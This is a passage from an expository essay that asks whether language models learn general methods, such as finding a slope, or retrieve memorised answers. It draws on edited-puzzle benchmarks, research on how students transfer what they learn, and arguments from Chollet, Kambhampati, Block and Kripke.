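| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with thinking | 80.0% | 25.1% | 29.2% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 35.3% | 13.2% | 13.5% |

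The models may have taken the edits for misprints. Someone who asks when two cars will meet probably means that they are driving towards each other, so a helpful assistant might answer that question instead. The last column shows scores after Yan and colleagues told the models that the problems were correct and that they should follow the literal meaning. This raised scores on edited problems by only about 5 points on average, so mistaking edits for misprints seems to explain a small part of the drop.

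But a single instruction may not overcome a strong tendency to treat problems as solvable. Thirty-two of the edited text problems have no solution, and no model got more than 14% of these right without help. When Yan and colleagues added both the note and an example of another unsolvable problem, GPT-4.5's score rose from 13% to 58%. It could evidently recognise many unsolvable problems but had treated them as solvable by default. DeepSeek-R1's score rose only from 3% to 11%.

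Most of the failures, however, were on solvable problems. Without the unsolvable ones, o1 would still have scored only about 34% on the edited problems.

A model can also detect an edit but reinterpret it to fit the original problem. In the Fibonacci puzzle, a pair of rabbits multiplies month by month. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) describes a version in which the pair is "permanently infertile". A model without extended reasoning correctly concluded that the population stays the same. A reasoning model dismissed that reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and returned to the Fibonacci numbers.

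### Famous puzzles made easy

RoR-Bench does not test whether models can solve the edited problems in another wording. Malek, Ge and colleagues (2025) included such a test in *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks*. They edited 97 famous puzzles to make each answer obvious, then retold 64 of the easy versions as different stories with the same logic.

In one famous puzzle, an island has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn into the third colour. Can they all become the same colour? Each meeting leaves the difference between any two of the numbers unchanged or changes it by 3. If all the chameleons were one colour, there would be none of the other two, so the difference between those two numbers would be 0. The starting differences are 2, 2 and 4. None of these is a multiple of 3, so no difference can reach 0 and the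 chameleons can't all become the same colour.

Malek and colleagues changed 13 to 15, so each purple chameleon can meet a yellow one and all the chameleons end up maroon. The retold version replaces the chameleons with supporters of three football clubs, two of which have 31 fans each.

On all 97 puzzles, accuracy fell from 75.3% to 19.6% for GPT-4o and from 87.6% to 74.2% for o3. On the 64 with a retold version, several of the models scored as follows:

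| Model | Famous puzzle | Easy version | Easy version, retold |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 73% | 75% | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 80% | 67% | 73% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 72% | 55% | 66% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 67% | 55% | 63% |
| o1 | 77% | 50% | 59% |
| GPT-4o | 58% | 33% | 52% |

All nine models in this comparison scored 5 to 19 points higher on the retold versions. The logic is the same, so the familiar wording itself seems to have lowered their scores. Retelling recovered 19 of the 25 points GPT-4o had lost, which suggests that replay was its main problem. It recovered only 9 of the 27 points o1 had lost. The remaining errors could reflect ambiguity or difficulty in the problem itself, or the new story may still have been similar enough to the old one to trigger replay.

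Counting wrong answers can also miss replay. o1 correctly said that the 15, 15 and 17 chameleons could all become one colour, but its reason was that the argument about multiples of 3 no longer ruled this out, and it did not show how the chameleons could do it. In the 97 easy versions, Malek and colleagues found material wrongly carried over from the famous puzzle in 38 of o1's solutions, 6 of which had the right final answer.

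### Ambiguous edits and human solvers

*The Riddle Riddle* (Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues, 2026) compared people with nine models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, all without extended thinking. In one of its 30 riddles, a cowboy rides into town on Sunday, stays one night and rides out on Sunday, which is possible because his horse is called Sunday. In the edited version, he rides out on Monday, so there is no trick.

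| | Original riddle | Edited riddle |
|---|---|---|
| Models | 84.9% | 50.7% |
| People | 50.5% | 80.5% |

More than 90% of the models' errors on edited riddles came from looking for a trick. Fascendini and colleagues also gave each model the first 40% of each original riddle and asked it to continue. The better a model could reproduce a riddle, the more likely it was to solve it and the less likely it was to solve the edited version. This is some of the most direct evidence that memory of a familiar problem can cause errors on an edited version.

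The comparison with people is less convincing, since the participants may have avoided the familiar answer because they didn't know it. Half of their answers to the original riddles were wrong, and the researchers excluded the few responses from people who already knew the riddle. A fairer comparison would use people who knew the originals well. People do over-apply familiar methods, which psychologists call the Einstellung effect. *MedEinst* (2026) applies the term to language models that stick to a familiar diagnosis after the details of a case change, which Gemini 2.5 Pro did at a rate of 60.9%.

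Some edited riddles are also odd questions. One asks what you call a fly with wings, and the wording "How is this possible?" suggests a puzzle even when there is none. Fascendini and colleagues found that some edited riddles had valid inventive answers as well as literal ones, and they counted both as correct in the results above.

Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues (2025), in *PHANTOM RECALL*, dealt with ambiguity by rewriting a puzzle whenever a model found a valid answer they hadn't intended. The leading models were almost perfect on the 25 classic puzzles but did much worse on 149 edited versions, where people clearly beat them. Other tests have contained mistakes. *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking* (2025) points out that an earlier study marked models as failing impossible river-crossing puzzles, which had six or more pairs of travellers and a boat for three.

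Researchers can avoid disputes about the right answer by accepting several. *Many Solutions, One Answer* (2026) removed clues from published logic puzzles so that other solutions became valid as well. Three open models chose the published solutions about as often as predicted from general search habits, with differences of less than 1 percentage point and margins of error of about 6. If the models had been replaying the published solutions, they should have chosen them more often than predicted. However, they may never have seen these puzzles in training, in which case they had no solutions to replay.

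### How newer models do

The published scores for MATH-Perturb and RoR-Bench cover models released by early 2025, so they are weak evidence about current ones. Most of the earlier failure on easy versions of famous puzzles had disappeared by o3, which did slightly better on the 64 easy versions than on the originals. Writing out more reasoning was not enough by itself to prevent failures. Compared with GPT-4.5, which does no extended thinking, o1 scored only about 3 points higher on RoR-Bench's edited problems, and DeepSeek-R1 scored about 4 points lower.

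In the 2026 riddle test, Gemini 3.1 Pro answered 91% of riddles correctly across both kinds and usually didn't look for a trick when there was none. Each of the other eight models looked for one in more than a third of its answers to edited riddles. None of the models used extended thinking, so the results are evidence about their quick answers, not the best they could do.

*The Model Says Walk* (2026) measures how an unusual condition affects models' quick answers. One question asks whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away when the car needs cleaning. Walking is the usual advice for a short trip, but the car has to be there to be cleaned. Six of seven open models preferred walking in all six phrasings, while GPT-OSS-120B preferred driving in all of them.

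The study compares the models' preference for walking with their preference on a trip to a coffee shop, using the score

s = log P(walk) − log P(drive)

In every model, s fell by 2 to 10 when the trip required bringing the car. If s is 8 for the coffee shop and the requirement lowers it by 5, the remaining 3 still means odds of about 20 to 1 in favour of walking. So the models took the requirement into account, but for most of them it didn't outweigh the usual association between short distances and walking.

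In *How reliable are LLMs when it comes to playing dice?*, Avena, Bet and Busoni (2026) tested eight pairs of models, with and without a chain of thought, on probability problems. One problem is a version of the Monty Hall problem. In the classic game, one of three doors hides a car. After the contestant chooses a door, the host opens another door that doesn't hide the car. Switching to the remaining closed door then wins two times out of three.

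In the new version, the contestant wants one particular sheep. The other doors hide a car and an ordinary sheep, and the host can't tell the sheep apart. He picks at random from the unchosen doors that hide a sheep, and reveals the ordinary one. This can happen in two ways:

- The contestant chose the wanted sheep (probability 1/3), so the host had to open the door with the ordinary one.
- The contestant chose the car (probability 1/3), and the host happened to pick the ordinary sheep, which has a combined probability of 1/6.

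The contestant already has the wanted sheep with probability (1/3)/(1/3 + 1/6) = 2/3, so should not switch. Several models still gave the classic answer, to switch.

The models averaged 96% on 50 textbook exercises and 59% on 20 counterintuitive problems, including this one. GPT-5.4 Thinking did best on the counterintuitive set, with 84%. Avena and colleagues conclude that current models are not genuine probabilistic reasoners. But the 59% average includes models without a chain of thought, which did considerably worse, and counterintuitive problems can be hard for reasons other than replay. The results are stronger evidence that the tested models are weak on certain problems than that they are generally unable to reason about probability.

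### Replay alongside a shared method

These tests mostly reveal errors in choosing a method rather than in carrying it out. A model that repeats the usual Monty Hall answer after the problem has changed may still calculate other probabilities correctly in any wording. It may also use the same method for slope questions however they are worded, since few of them are famous enough for a model to have memorised their answers.

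A model that passes these tests could still rely on templates. If its training data contains many questions about perpendicular lines, for example, it may have a separate template for those questions and pick the right template each time.

Comparing replay across wordings would be more informative. Researchers could ask how much x changes per unit of y using points, a table, a story about a tank and a code function. If a model answered 2 instead of 1/2 only for the points, it would probably be using a template for that wording. If it made the same mistake in all four, its method would be wrong but quite possibly the same each time.

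## How students who know the slope formula handle new wordings

People can also learn a method in one wording and then fail to use it in another. Psychologists call the effect of earlier learning on a new task "transfer", and some of their research on it concerns slope. These studies are a useful comparison for language models, because few people would say that a student who struggles with a new kind of slope question has only memorised answers.

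### Staircases, slides and roofs

In 1996, Joanne Lobato, who studies mathematics education, tested 139 high-school algebra students after a six-week unit on slope and linear functions. In class they had learned to fit a stair step to a sloping object, then divide the step's height (the rise) by its horizontal length (the run). The exam included familiar tasks as well as two new ones, a playground slide and the roof of a house. Lobato (2012), in *The Actor-Oriented Transfer Perspective and Its Contributions to Educational Research and Practice*, gives the results:

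| Find the slope of | In the unit? | Correct |
|---|---|---|
| A staircase | Yes | 87% |
| A line | Yes | 80% |
| A playground slide | No | 40% |
| A roof | No | 33% |

If each figure refers to a single question, at least 47% of the students (80 − 33), or about 65 of them, found the slope of the line but not of the roof. Lobato had expected much better scores. In earlier work on calculus problems, students had transferred their learning almost completely when the old and new tasks shared a solution method they had practised a lot.

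She then interviewed some of the students about the slide. They all remembered that slope is "rise divided by run" and saw that it applied, but they chose the wrong lengths. One student, Jarek, used the height of the ladder as the rise and the length of the platform at the top as the run. Suppose the ladder is 6 feet high, the platform is 3 feet long and the sloping part covers 8 feet of ground. The slope is then 6/8 = 0.75, but Jarek's choice gives 6/3 = 2.

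Lobato thinks Jarek was looking for a stair step. The ladder and platform are the only part of the slide where something that goes up joins something that goes across, as on the staircases in class. An expert would see that the step has to fit the part that slopes, but Jarek apparently hadn't learned this. He knew the formula but misread the situation, much as a solver might misread the tank problem and divide the minutes by the litres.

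### A shortcut that worked in class

In a later study with Amy Ellis and Ricardo Muñoz, Lobato found an error in the students' method itself. The students she interviewed were among the stronger ones in a ninth-grade class that had spent much longer than usual on slope, and they had found slopes correctly in the teacher's quizzes. One interview question showed a table of water leaking from a tap at 8 ounces an hour. Many students looked only at the change in the amount of water, so when 10 ounces had leaked in 1.25 hours, they gave the slope as 10 instead of 10/1.25 = 8.

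Recordings of the lessons suggested that this came from the teaching. The teacher often described slope as what a quantity "goes up by", and the class used tables in which x rose by 1 from row to row. In such a table, the change in y from row to row equals the slope, so a student can skip the division and still be right. In a table with 2, 4 and 6 in the x column and 3, 7 and 11 in the y column, this shortcut gives 4 instead of 2.

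A test made up of tables with steps of 1 couldn't distinguish these students from ones who divide. Lobato points out more generally that several models of a student's thinking can fit the same performance, and de Varda and colleagues say the same of language models. Wrong answers on a new task can also have different causes. Jarek knew he had to divide but picked the wrong lengths, while the students with the leaking tap didn't divide.

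Lobato and her colleagues then changed the lessons to use tables with uneven steps and had students talk about pairs of quantities, such as 5 seconds for 7 centimetres. Afterwards, they gave seventh graders a table for a pool that held 0, 6, 10 and 18 gallons after 0, 3, 5 and 9 minutes. In the class with the new lessons, 88% of students worked with both quantities and found the rate of 2 gallons a minute. In another class, which covered the same content in a different way, 33% reasoned this way.

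One of the successful students saw that 4 gallons had flowed in 2 minutes, halved both numbers to get 2 gallons in 1 minute, and then built the amounts back up. This comes close to the slope formula, but the student scaled both quantities instead of dividing one by the other. Lobato regards this reasoning as progress that a stricter test would have missed.

### Whether transfer can fail

Researchers traditionally decide in advance which method students must use on a new task to show transfer. Lobato's alternative, actor-oriented transfer, counts any influence of earlier learning on how students approach the task, even if they get it wrong. She argues that a low score can hide much of what they carried over.

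In a 1989 experiment, Miriam Bassok and Keith Holyoak taught some ninth graders a physics formula for constant acceleration, then gave them algebra problems with the same structure. In one, a tree's diameter grows steadily from 8 to 56 millimetres over 24 months, which is 2 millimetres a month. The students solved 94% of the algebra problems but used the physics formula on only 10%, relying instead on methods they had used before the lessons. By the researchers' measure, the students showed little transfer, although they could clearly do the problems.

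Lobato also applies the idea to less successful work. Patrick Thompson had asked a sixth grader, JJ, how long a turtle moving at 25 centimetres a second takes to travel 200 centimetres. She drew 25-centimetre segments until they reached 200 and counted eight. When he asked what speed would cover 200 centimetres in 7 seconds, she guessed a speed, tested it and tried another instead of dividing 200 by 7. Thompson considers this complete transfer in Lobato's sense, because JJ thought of speed as a length both times.

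In Lobato's view, Jarek also carried over his whole idea of slope, including its flaws. The psychologist Stephen Reed sees only a partial success, because Jarek got the rise right and the run wrong. The disagreement affects how slope might be taught. On Reed's account, a teacher might show Jarek worked examples with the missing horizontal line drawn in. Lobato and her colleagues, including Daniel Siebert in work published in 2002, instead had students identify what they were trying to measure, such as steepness, and then build a ratio for it.

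If Jarek's answer is complete transfer, it is hard to see what would count as a failure. Lobato largely accepts this. She assumes that transfer occurs and tries to find out what students carried over. Others doubt that the concept is worth keeping. Hohensee and Lobato (2021), in *Transfer of Learning*, mention researchers who see no difference between transfer and learning, and Carraher and Schliemann (2002), in *The Transfer Dilemma*, argue that transfer is not a sound basis for explaining how students learn from what they already know.

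Actor-oriented transfer can't serve as a pass mark for students or models, because even a model that gets every tank question wrong has carried something over from its training. But claims about *what* a student carried over can be tested and found wrong. If tables with steps of 1 encouraged students to ignore time, lessons with uneven steps should make that error less common. The pool results fit this prediction, although the two classes may also have differed in many other ways.

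### Recognising a problem from its first words

Even people who are good at a subject rely on wording. In 1977, Dan Hinsley, John Hayes and Herbert Simon found that people with experience of algebra word problems could often identify a problem's type after hearing only its opening phrase. After "a river steamer", they expected a question about travelling with and against the current.

Blessing and Ross (1994), in *Problem Content Affects the Categorization and Solutions of Problems*, tested whether such cues also affect people's answers. They wrote algebra problems in sets of three that had the same solution but different stories. One story was typical of that type of problem, one was neutral, and one was typical of another type, as when a distance problem was told as a question about interest. Their subjects were university students who had graduated from a selective mathematics and science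 school. Twelve read the problems phrase by phrase and tried to identify the type. Another 24 had three minutes to solve each problem and received part marks for partly correct solutions.

| Story | Share of the text read before identifying the type | Type identified by the end | Average mark when solving |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical | 29% | 48 of 48 | 0.73 |
| Neutral | 55% | 44 of 48 | 0.77 |
| Misleading | 79% | 35 of 48 | 0.64 |

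These students scored 0.13 marks lower with a misleading story than with a neutral one, and they took about 25 seconds longer to write down an equation. A typical story didn't improve their marks on these simple problems, but it helped another 16 graduates of the same school when Blessing and Ross added irrelevant information (0.66 against 0.58 for a neutral story). The students probably knew the methods and used the story to choose between them, so a similar drop in a language model's score would not be enough to show that it had memorised its solutions.

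Koedinger (2008) reports that students do better with words on simpler problems and with symbols on more complex ones. Which wording is easier can therefore depend on the difficulty of the problem, even for the same learners. Yet in a survey of 105 mathematics teachers cited by Koedinger and Nathan (2004), more agreed than disagreed that students should master equations before attempting the same problems in words.

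### What novices and experts see as the same problem

The best-known study of how people group problems is *Categorization and Representation of Physics Problems by Experts and Novices* (Chi, Feltovich and Glaser, 1981). Chi, Feltovich and Glaser gave 24 textbook problems on cards to eight undergraduates who had just finished a mechanics course and eight advanced PhD students. They asked both groups to sort the problems by how they would solve them, without working them out.

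The undergraduates and the PhD students both made between eight and nine piles on average, but they grouped the problems differently. All eight undergraduates put a problem about a merry-go-round with one about a rotating disk, and seven of them paired two problems about blocks on slopes. Six of the eight PhD students paired problems that looked nothing alike but could both be solved by conservation of energy. The PhD students also took longer, about 45 seconds a problem compared with 30, perhaps because it takes longer to identify the principle than the objects.

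Physics problems about the same objects often use the same law, so Chi and colleagues then wrote 20 new problems that paired the same objects with different laws. Two of them were identical except for the question at the end. One novice sorted the problems entirely by surface features, and labelled two momentum problems "conservation of energy" because their stories mentioned energy. A professor sorted all but one by the relevant law. A fourth-year undergraduate was in between, and used the laws but split the force problems into separate piles for different objects. The published sorts come from one person at each level, so they illustrate the progression but don't measure how common it is.

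Experts and novices also differ less than they first appear to. In another task, novices marked nearly all the words that experts marked as important, so the two groups seem to differ mainly in what they infer from the words. Hardiman, Dufresne and Mestre (1989), in *The relation between problem categorization and problem solving among experts and novices*, found that experts were worse at judging which problems had similar solutions when the surface features were alike, and that novices could sometimes use the underlying principles.

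Experts also make early guesses. One of the physicists in the 1981 study named a possible principle after reading about a fifth of each problem on average, then used the rest to confirm or reject it. A model that made the same early guess but skipped the check would fail as many models did on edited puzzles.

A person can recognise a principle in many settings without holding it in one abstract form. Lobato describes a case study by Joseph Wagner of a college student, Jason, who was learning that large samples tend to represent a population better than small ones. Jason reasoned about people doing "more or less well" in problems about skill, such as skiing or squash, and about large and small groups in problems about coin tosses and births. According to Wagner, he came to see these as the same kind of problem by connecting the two ways of thinking, each of which still suited its own settings.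 The equivalent in a language model would be closer to linked templates or a patchwork than to a single shared method. Goudarzi and colleagues' clusters of model activity are also relevant to which problems a solver groups together, but they are too coarse to settle the question.

### Where the comparison with models breaks down

Students who have learned a method often apply it better to some wordings than to others. So failure on a new wording isn't enough to show that a language model retrieves its answers, though it doesn't show that the model has a general method either. How to interpret a failure depends heavily on the number of examples behind it.

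A student may do a few hundred slope exercises in a six-week unit, and Lobato's students had not practised on roofs. Ruis and colleagues found their 20 documents on calculating slopes in a sample of 2.5 billion tokens. At that rate, a trillion tokens would contain about 8,000 such documents, and probably more, because the researchers looked only near the top of the rankings. A model's failure on roofs is therefore harder to blame on lack of practice than a student's. Its success on roofs is also less impressive, since it has probably read about the pitch of roofs many times.

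Models and students can also find different parts of a problem hard. Lobato describes physics students who could do the calculus they needed but struggled to decide which variables to apply it to. Without a chain of thought, Llama-3 8B was better at writing the right expression for a word problem than at evaluating that expression.

The same wrong answer can have different causes. A model that gives the slope for the leaking tap as 10 may have learned from tables with steps of 1, as the students apparently did. It may instead have tried to divide 10 by 1.25 and failed, or copied a number from the question. Lobato could ask her students what they were thinking and compare their answers with recordings of their lessons. A model's account of its own method is less dependable, as Claude's explanation of 36 + 59 showed, and influence scores are a much rougher record of what it was taught than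 lesson recordings. But researchers can give a model the same question hundreds of times with different time steps, or change its internal activity while it answers, which they can't do with a student.

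## Whether to call it learning or retrieval

A method can be both learned and retrieved. An adult who remembers the slope formula from school and uses it on a new pair of points is retrieving it from memory, but few people would say this adult never learned to find slopes. Much of the argument about language models therefore depends on what a model is thought to retrieve.

### An answer, a worked solution or a method

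For the line through (2, 3) and (6, 11), a solver might retrieve any of these:

- The answer, 2, stored together with the question. This is no help with the line through (1, 4) and (3, 10).
- A worked solution, such as "11 − 3 = 8, 6 − 2 = 4, 8/4 = 2". The solver copies the steps and swaps in the new numbers, which works as long as the new question resembles the old one. If the stored solution came from a table in which x rises by 1, it may leave out the division, and so will anyone who copies it.
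- The method, (y2 − y1)/(x2 − x1). The solver still has to decide which number goes where and do the arithmetic.

We normally say that someone who retrieves the method has learned to find slopes, while someone who retrieves only the answer has learned a single fact. Copying a worked solution is harder to classify, because a student who can adapt one to enough different questions has in effect learned the method.

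### Kambhampati's "approximate retrieval"

Subbarao Kambhampati of Arizona State University, whose background is in planning algorithms, is the best-known defender of the retrieval view. In *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?*, a July 2026 essay in Quanta Magazine, he says that models perform "approximate retrieval", which he places between pattern matching and reasoning but closer to pattern matching. In his account, a model absorbs a huge number of examples of solution steps and stitches similar steps together. "Most of the time they probably are not learning the algorithm," he says.

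Much of his evidence concerns the chain of thought, which he compares to mumbling words to jog one's memory. In 2025, his lab replaced a model's correct working with incorrect or irrelevant working, and the model did no worse on a formal reasoning task. Quanta Magazine also describes work from Northeastern University and Berkeley in which 30% to 60% of the steps open models wrote had minimal effect on their answers to maths questions.

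Researchers could try this on slope by changing "11 − 3 = 8" to "11 − 3 = 12" in a model's working and letting the model finish. If it answers 3 (12/4), it is using the working. If it still answers 2, it either corrected the error or got the answer in some other way. That other way could be a calculation inside the network, as when Claude added 36 and 59 by a method it didn't describe, so written working that has no effect on the answer is weak evidence of retrieval.

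The experiments on months are a problem for the view that models retrieve whole answers. When Feucht and colleagues put October into a question about April, the model gave the right answer for October, which was not the answer to either original question. Kambhampati could reply that the narrow rules behind such sums are approximate retrieval too. But "approximate retrieval" is then loose enough to cover a collection of heuristics, which makes the claim hard to test.

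His idea of an "inference horizon", a limit on how far a model can follow the steps it was trained on, is easier to test. Ye and colleagues trained a model on problems with up to 21 operations, and it solved 84.3% of problems with 32. If it had made only random slips, at a constant rate per operation, it would have solved about 99.2%. Its method therefore got worse beyond the lengths it was trained on, but still worked most of the time. Calculating a slope takes only two subtractions and a division, so such a horizon is unlikely to matter for it.

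Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI rejects some of the research behind this debate. He attributes the failures that Apple researchers reported in 2025 to a training quirk in models that are now obsolete, and says that models from GPT-5.5 onwards don't have the problem. Tal Linzen, who works at New York University and Google, wants a system that can apply an algorithm reliably, whether or not people call that reasoning.

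### Chollet's store of programs

François Chollet, who created the Keras software library and the ARC-AGI reasoning puzzles, regards a language model as a store of small programs. In *How I think about LLM prompt engineering* (October 2023), he wrote that part of a prompt acts as a key that selects a program, and the rest is the program's input. In "find the slope of the line through (2, 3) and (6, 11)", the four numbers would be the input and the other words the key. The store is continuous, so a slightly different key selects a nearby program that behaves almost the same way.

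On this picture, a mild rewording should change a model's behaviour slightly, while the tank story, whose key is further away, could lead to a program with quite different weaknesses. Some of the evidence fits, since the neurons that Naganna and colleagues found in symbols, word problems and code had similar but often not identical roles. But that finding fits a shared method with several reading stages about equally well, because two nearby programs that use mostly the same neurons are hard to tell apart from one program that a model can reach in two ways.

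*François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, a forum post, reproduces a later statement in which he distinguishes two things that people call reasoning. The first is retrieving a memorised program for solving equations such as ax + b = c, the post's example. He considers this "just a higher order version" of memorising the answers, and said models could do it, though badly. The second is working out how to solve the equation when one knows only how to add, subtract, multiply and divide. He said models could not do this on their own.

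Chollet could therefore accept that a model has a slope method that works in every wording, and still say that it retrieved the method. He applies the same standard to people, telling his readers that they probably memorised their procedure for ax + b = c at school. He questions whether using a known method shows intelligence, which leaves open whether the model has learned the method.

Chollet also distinguishes between two kinds of abstraction, according to The Decoder's *François Chollet on the end of scaling*. One detects similarity in measurable features, and the other identifies structures that are the same even though they look different. A model needs only the first kind to group one two-point question with another, but it needs the second to recognise that a tank story has the same structure as a table, unless it has already encountered many such pairs.

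### How Chollet's view has changed

In June 2024, Chollet said on the Dwarkesh Podcast that he would change his mind about language models if there were a critical mass of cases in which a model dealt with something truly new to it. He also said that a model trained on millions of puzzles similar to his would still be using memorisation.

By January 2026, Chollet had partly changed his view. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI reasoning systems had shown "non-zero fluid intelligence" and could adapt to tasks somewhat outside what they knew. But they also argued that a model's reasoning still depended on how well its training covered the subject, and that this applied to the 2025 gold medals at the International Mathematical Olympiad.

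One of their examples shows how hard it is to be sure a task is new. They gave Gemini 3 Deep Think a puzzle as a grid of numbers, without mentioning colours, and its working referred to 3 as green and 6 as magenta. ARC-AGI uses the same colours for those numbers, so the model had very probably seen a good deal of ARC-AGI material in training, though it need not have seen the answer to that puzzle. Similarly, a model can be familiar with the format of a slope question without having stored its answer.

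The next version of the test, ARC-AGI-3, consists of small games without instructions, so the player has to discover the rules and the goal. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that the model scored 62.7% with the standard set-up and 99.9% with one that preserved its reasoning between requests. On 96% of levels, it needed fewer actions than the median person tested. It wrote down the rules of unfamiliar games as logical statements, in a shorthand it had developed.

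After these results, Chollet said progress was twice as fast as he had predicted and brought forward his forecast for artificial general intelligence, according to Pixel Magazine's *GPT-6 Astra baralha benchmarks, mas acelera previsão de AGI* (2026). ARC Prize, the organisation behind the test, defines this as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can. Astra now learns as efficiently as a human in at least one kind of game, so the claim that language models can only retrieve stored programs no longer holds for the strongest ones.

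Earlier low scores on ARC-AGI-3 were partly due to how the test was run. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did much better once it could keep its reasoning and condense long histories. It then solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. When a model fails to acquire a new skill, the reason may simply be that it no longer has access to its earlier reasoning.

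### Unlike retrieval, or further along a scale?

Ruis and colleagues tested whether models retrieve the answers to intermediate steps, such as 11 − 3 = 8. Their evidence counts against this, and they write that the models' strategy "looks unlike retrieval". That seems to contradict both Kambhampati and Chollet, but Chollet's claim is about stored methods rather than stored answers, so he and Ruis and colleagues could both be right about slope problems.

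Ruis and colleagues also use "synthesis" differently from Chollet. They mean that a model combines procedural knowledge from many documents during training, while he means that it builds a new program when the question arrives. A model could have assembled its slope method from thousands of web pages and still build no new program when asked for a slope. Ruis and colleagues disagree more substantially with Kambhampati, who doubts that models usually learn the algorithm at all. The influence scores can't settle that disagreement, because they suggest that models use a general procedure for new numbers but don't show whether it extends to new wordings.

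Others doubt that memorising and generalising differ in kind. Chollet compares the two to studious pupils who can't deviate from what they have memorised and clever pupils who improvise. In a reply printed with *François Chollet on the limitations of LLMs in reasoning*, a reader asks why the mediocre pupil couldn't be GPT-4 and the smart one GPT-6. That was a good guess, given Astra's results, but it doesn't prove that the difference is only one of degree, because developers also changed how they train models in the meantime, besides making them more capable.

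For slope, one such scale counts how many questions a stored item helps with. If all coordinates are whole numbers from 0 to 100, a stored answer helps with one question. The fact that 11 − 3 = 8 helps with the 10,201 questions in which the first point has height 3 and the second has height 11. A template for two points helps with all 104 million questions, and a shared method also helps with the tables and tank stories. The scale has no obvious point where memorising ends and learning begins, but the items at either end are very different.

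### Block's machine

The philosopher Ned Block argued in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* (1981) that even if a model answered every question correctly, it would matter which of these items it had stored. He imagined a machine that can hold any typed conversation for an hour. Its programmers have listed every sensible conversation of that length. Each time someone types a line, the machine finds a listed conversation that begins with the exchange so far and sends the next line.

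The machine would pass for an intelligent person, but Block concluded that it has no intelligence of its own, because its programmers thought of every reply. Whether something is intelligent therefore depends on how it produces its behaviour as well as on the behaviour. Block accepted that nobody could build such a machine, since the list would be far too long, but his argument is about what "intelligent" means, so it only requires that we can imagine the machine.

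A version of Block's thought experiment for slope is small enough to build. One program looks up answers in a table covering all 104 million questions with whole-number coordinates from 0 to 100, while another subtracts and divides. They give the same answers to those questions, but only the second has a method. In practice, this difference matters mostly because it affects what happens with a coordinate of 101. Block would go further and see a difference between the programs even if nobody ever asked about 101.

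A third program might follow the slope formula but look up each subtraction and division in a table. Block's argument doesn't count against this program in the same way. People use multiplication tables like this, and Claude has what amounts to a stored table of one-digit sums. Finding stored facts inside a model therefore doesn't show that it lacks a method, because those facts may be the small steps that its method uses rather than answers to whole questions.

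### Kripke's puzzle

Right answers also don't show which rule a solver follows. In *Wittgenstein on Rules and Private Language* (1982), the philosopher Saul Kripke imagined someone who has never added numbers as large as 57. This person may always have meant "quus" by "plus", where quus is an operation that gives the ordinary sum when both numbers are below 57 and 5 otherwise. All the person's past answers fit both rules, but for 68 and 57, addition gives 125 and quus gives 5.

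No matter how many right answers someone gives, more than one rule will fit them. For example, a rule could give the ordinary slope when every coordinate is at most 100, and 5 otherwise. This rule would fit every correct slope answer in the study by Ruis and colleagues, which used no coordinates above 100.

Nobody expects a model to have learned that rule, but some mistaken rules are quite plausible. The students who left out the division were right on every table in which x rose by 1. A model might similarly have learned to divide by the horizontal distance while ignoring its direction:

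(y2 − y1)/|x2 − x1|

This rule gives the correct slope whenever the second point is to the right of the first, as it is in many textbook examples. For the points (6, 11) and (2, 3), in that order, it gives −8/4 = −2 instead of 2. In their summary, Ruis and colleagues include a slope question for which both Cohere models took reasonable steps but got the sign wrong. One example can't show whether the error was a slip or came from a wrong rule. Researchers could find out by giving the models many pairs of points in both orders. Random slips would affect both orders, but this rule would fail only when the second point is on the left.

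Kripke argued that looking inside a solver doesn't fully remove the doubt. A machine can break down, and whether an output counts as a breakdown depends on which rule we think the machine should follow. Still, internal evidence can make some rules far more likely than others. A model that ignores direction must discard the sign of the horizontal change somewhere, and researchers could look for this by patching. Nanda and colleagues had good reason to expect their network to get sums right that they hadn't tried, because they knew how it worked.

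Kripke's own answer, which he found in Wittgenstein, is that we say people have grasped addition when their answers agree with ours often enough, and we then treat the exceptions as mistakes. This suggests that we should look for reasonable standards for having learned a method, rather than proof of it.

### Four criteria for having learned a method

A model that has learned the slope method should be able to apply it to new numbers and wordings, recognise when it doesn't apply, and combine it with other methods. The table lists a question for each of these abilities.

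| Criterion | Question | Right answer | Mistake to look for |
|---|---|---|---|
| New numbers | What is the slope of the line from (2.5, −1) to (−1.5, 7)? | −2 | 2, from ignoring direction |
| New wordings | A symmetrical roof is 12 metres wide, and its ridge is 3 metres above the tops of the walls. How steep is each side? | 1/2 | 1/4, from using the full width |
| Where it doesn't apply | A tank holds 3 litres after 2 minutes, 11 after 6 and 12 after 7. At what steady rate does it fill? | It doesn't fill steadily | 2, from using only the first two amounts |
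| Combination | How much height does the line from (2, 3) to (6, 11) gain per unit of distance along the line? | 8/√80, or about 0.89 | 2, the ordinary slope |

The last question requires Pythagoras' theorem as well, because the distance along the line is √(4² + 8²) = √80.

A model doesn't have to answer every question of each kind correctly, any more than a student does. Its errors should mostly be slips in arithmetic, and not much more common in one wording than another. One question of each kind would be too few, since that question may have been in the model's training data. The Cohere models' accuracy on slope questions shows only that they could handle new numbers within a narrow range.

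Models have often failed when a familiar method doesn't apply, as they did on RoR-Bench's unsolvable problems. But GPT-4.5 improved when given a hint, which showed that a model that can recognise an exception doesn't always do so by default.

Chollet would presumably add efficiency, meaning how few examples a model needs. This is a reasonable requirement for intelligence, but it seems wrong for having learned a method. A student who needs a thousand exercises to master slope has still learned it by the end.

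### What the proofs of 2026 imply

In 2026, language models solved mathematical problems that had been open for decades. In May, an OpenAI model solved the unit distance problem, which asks how many pairs among n points in the plane can be exactly one unit apart. GPT-5.6 Sol proved the cycle double cover conjecture, which says that some collection of loops covers every line in a network exactly twice, as long as there is no line whose removal would split a connected part of the network in two.

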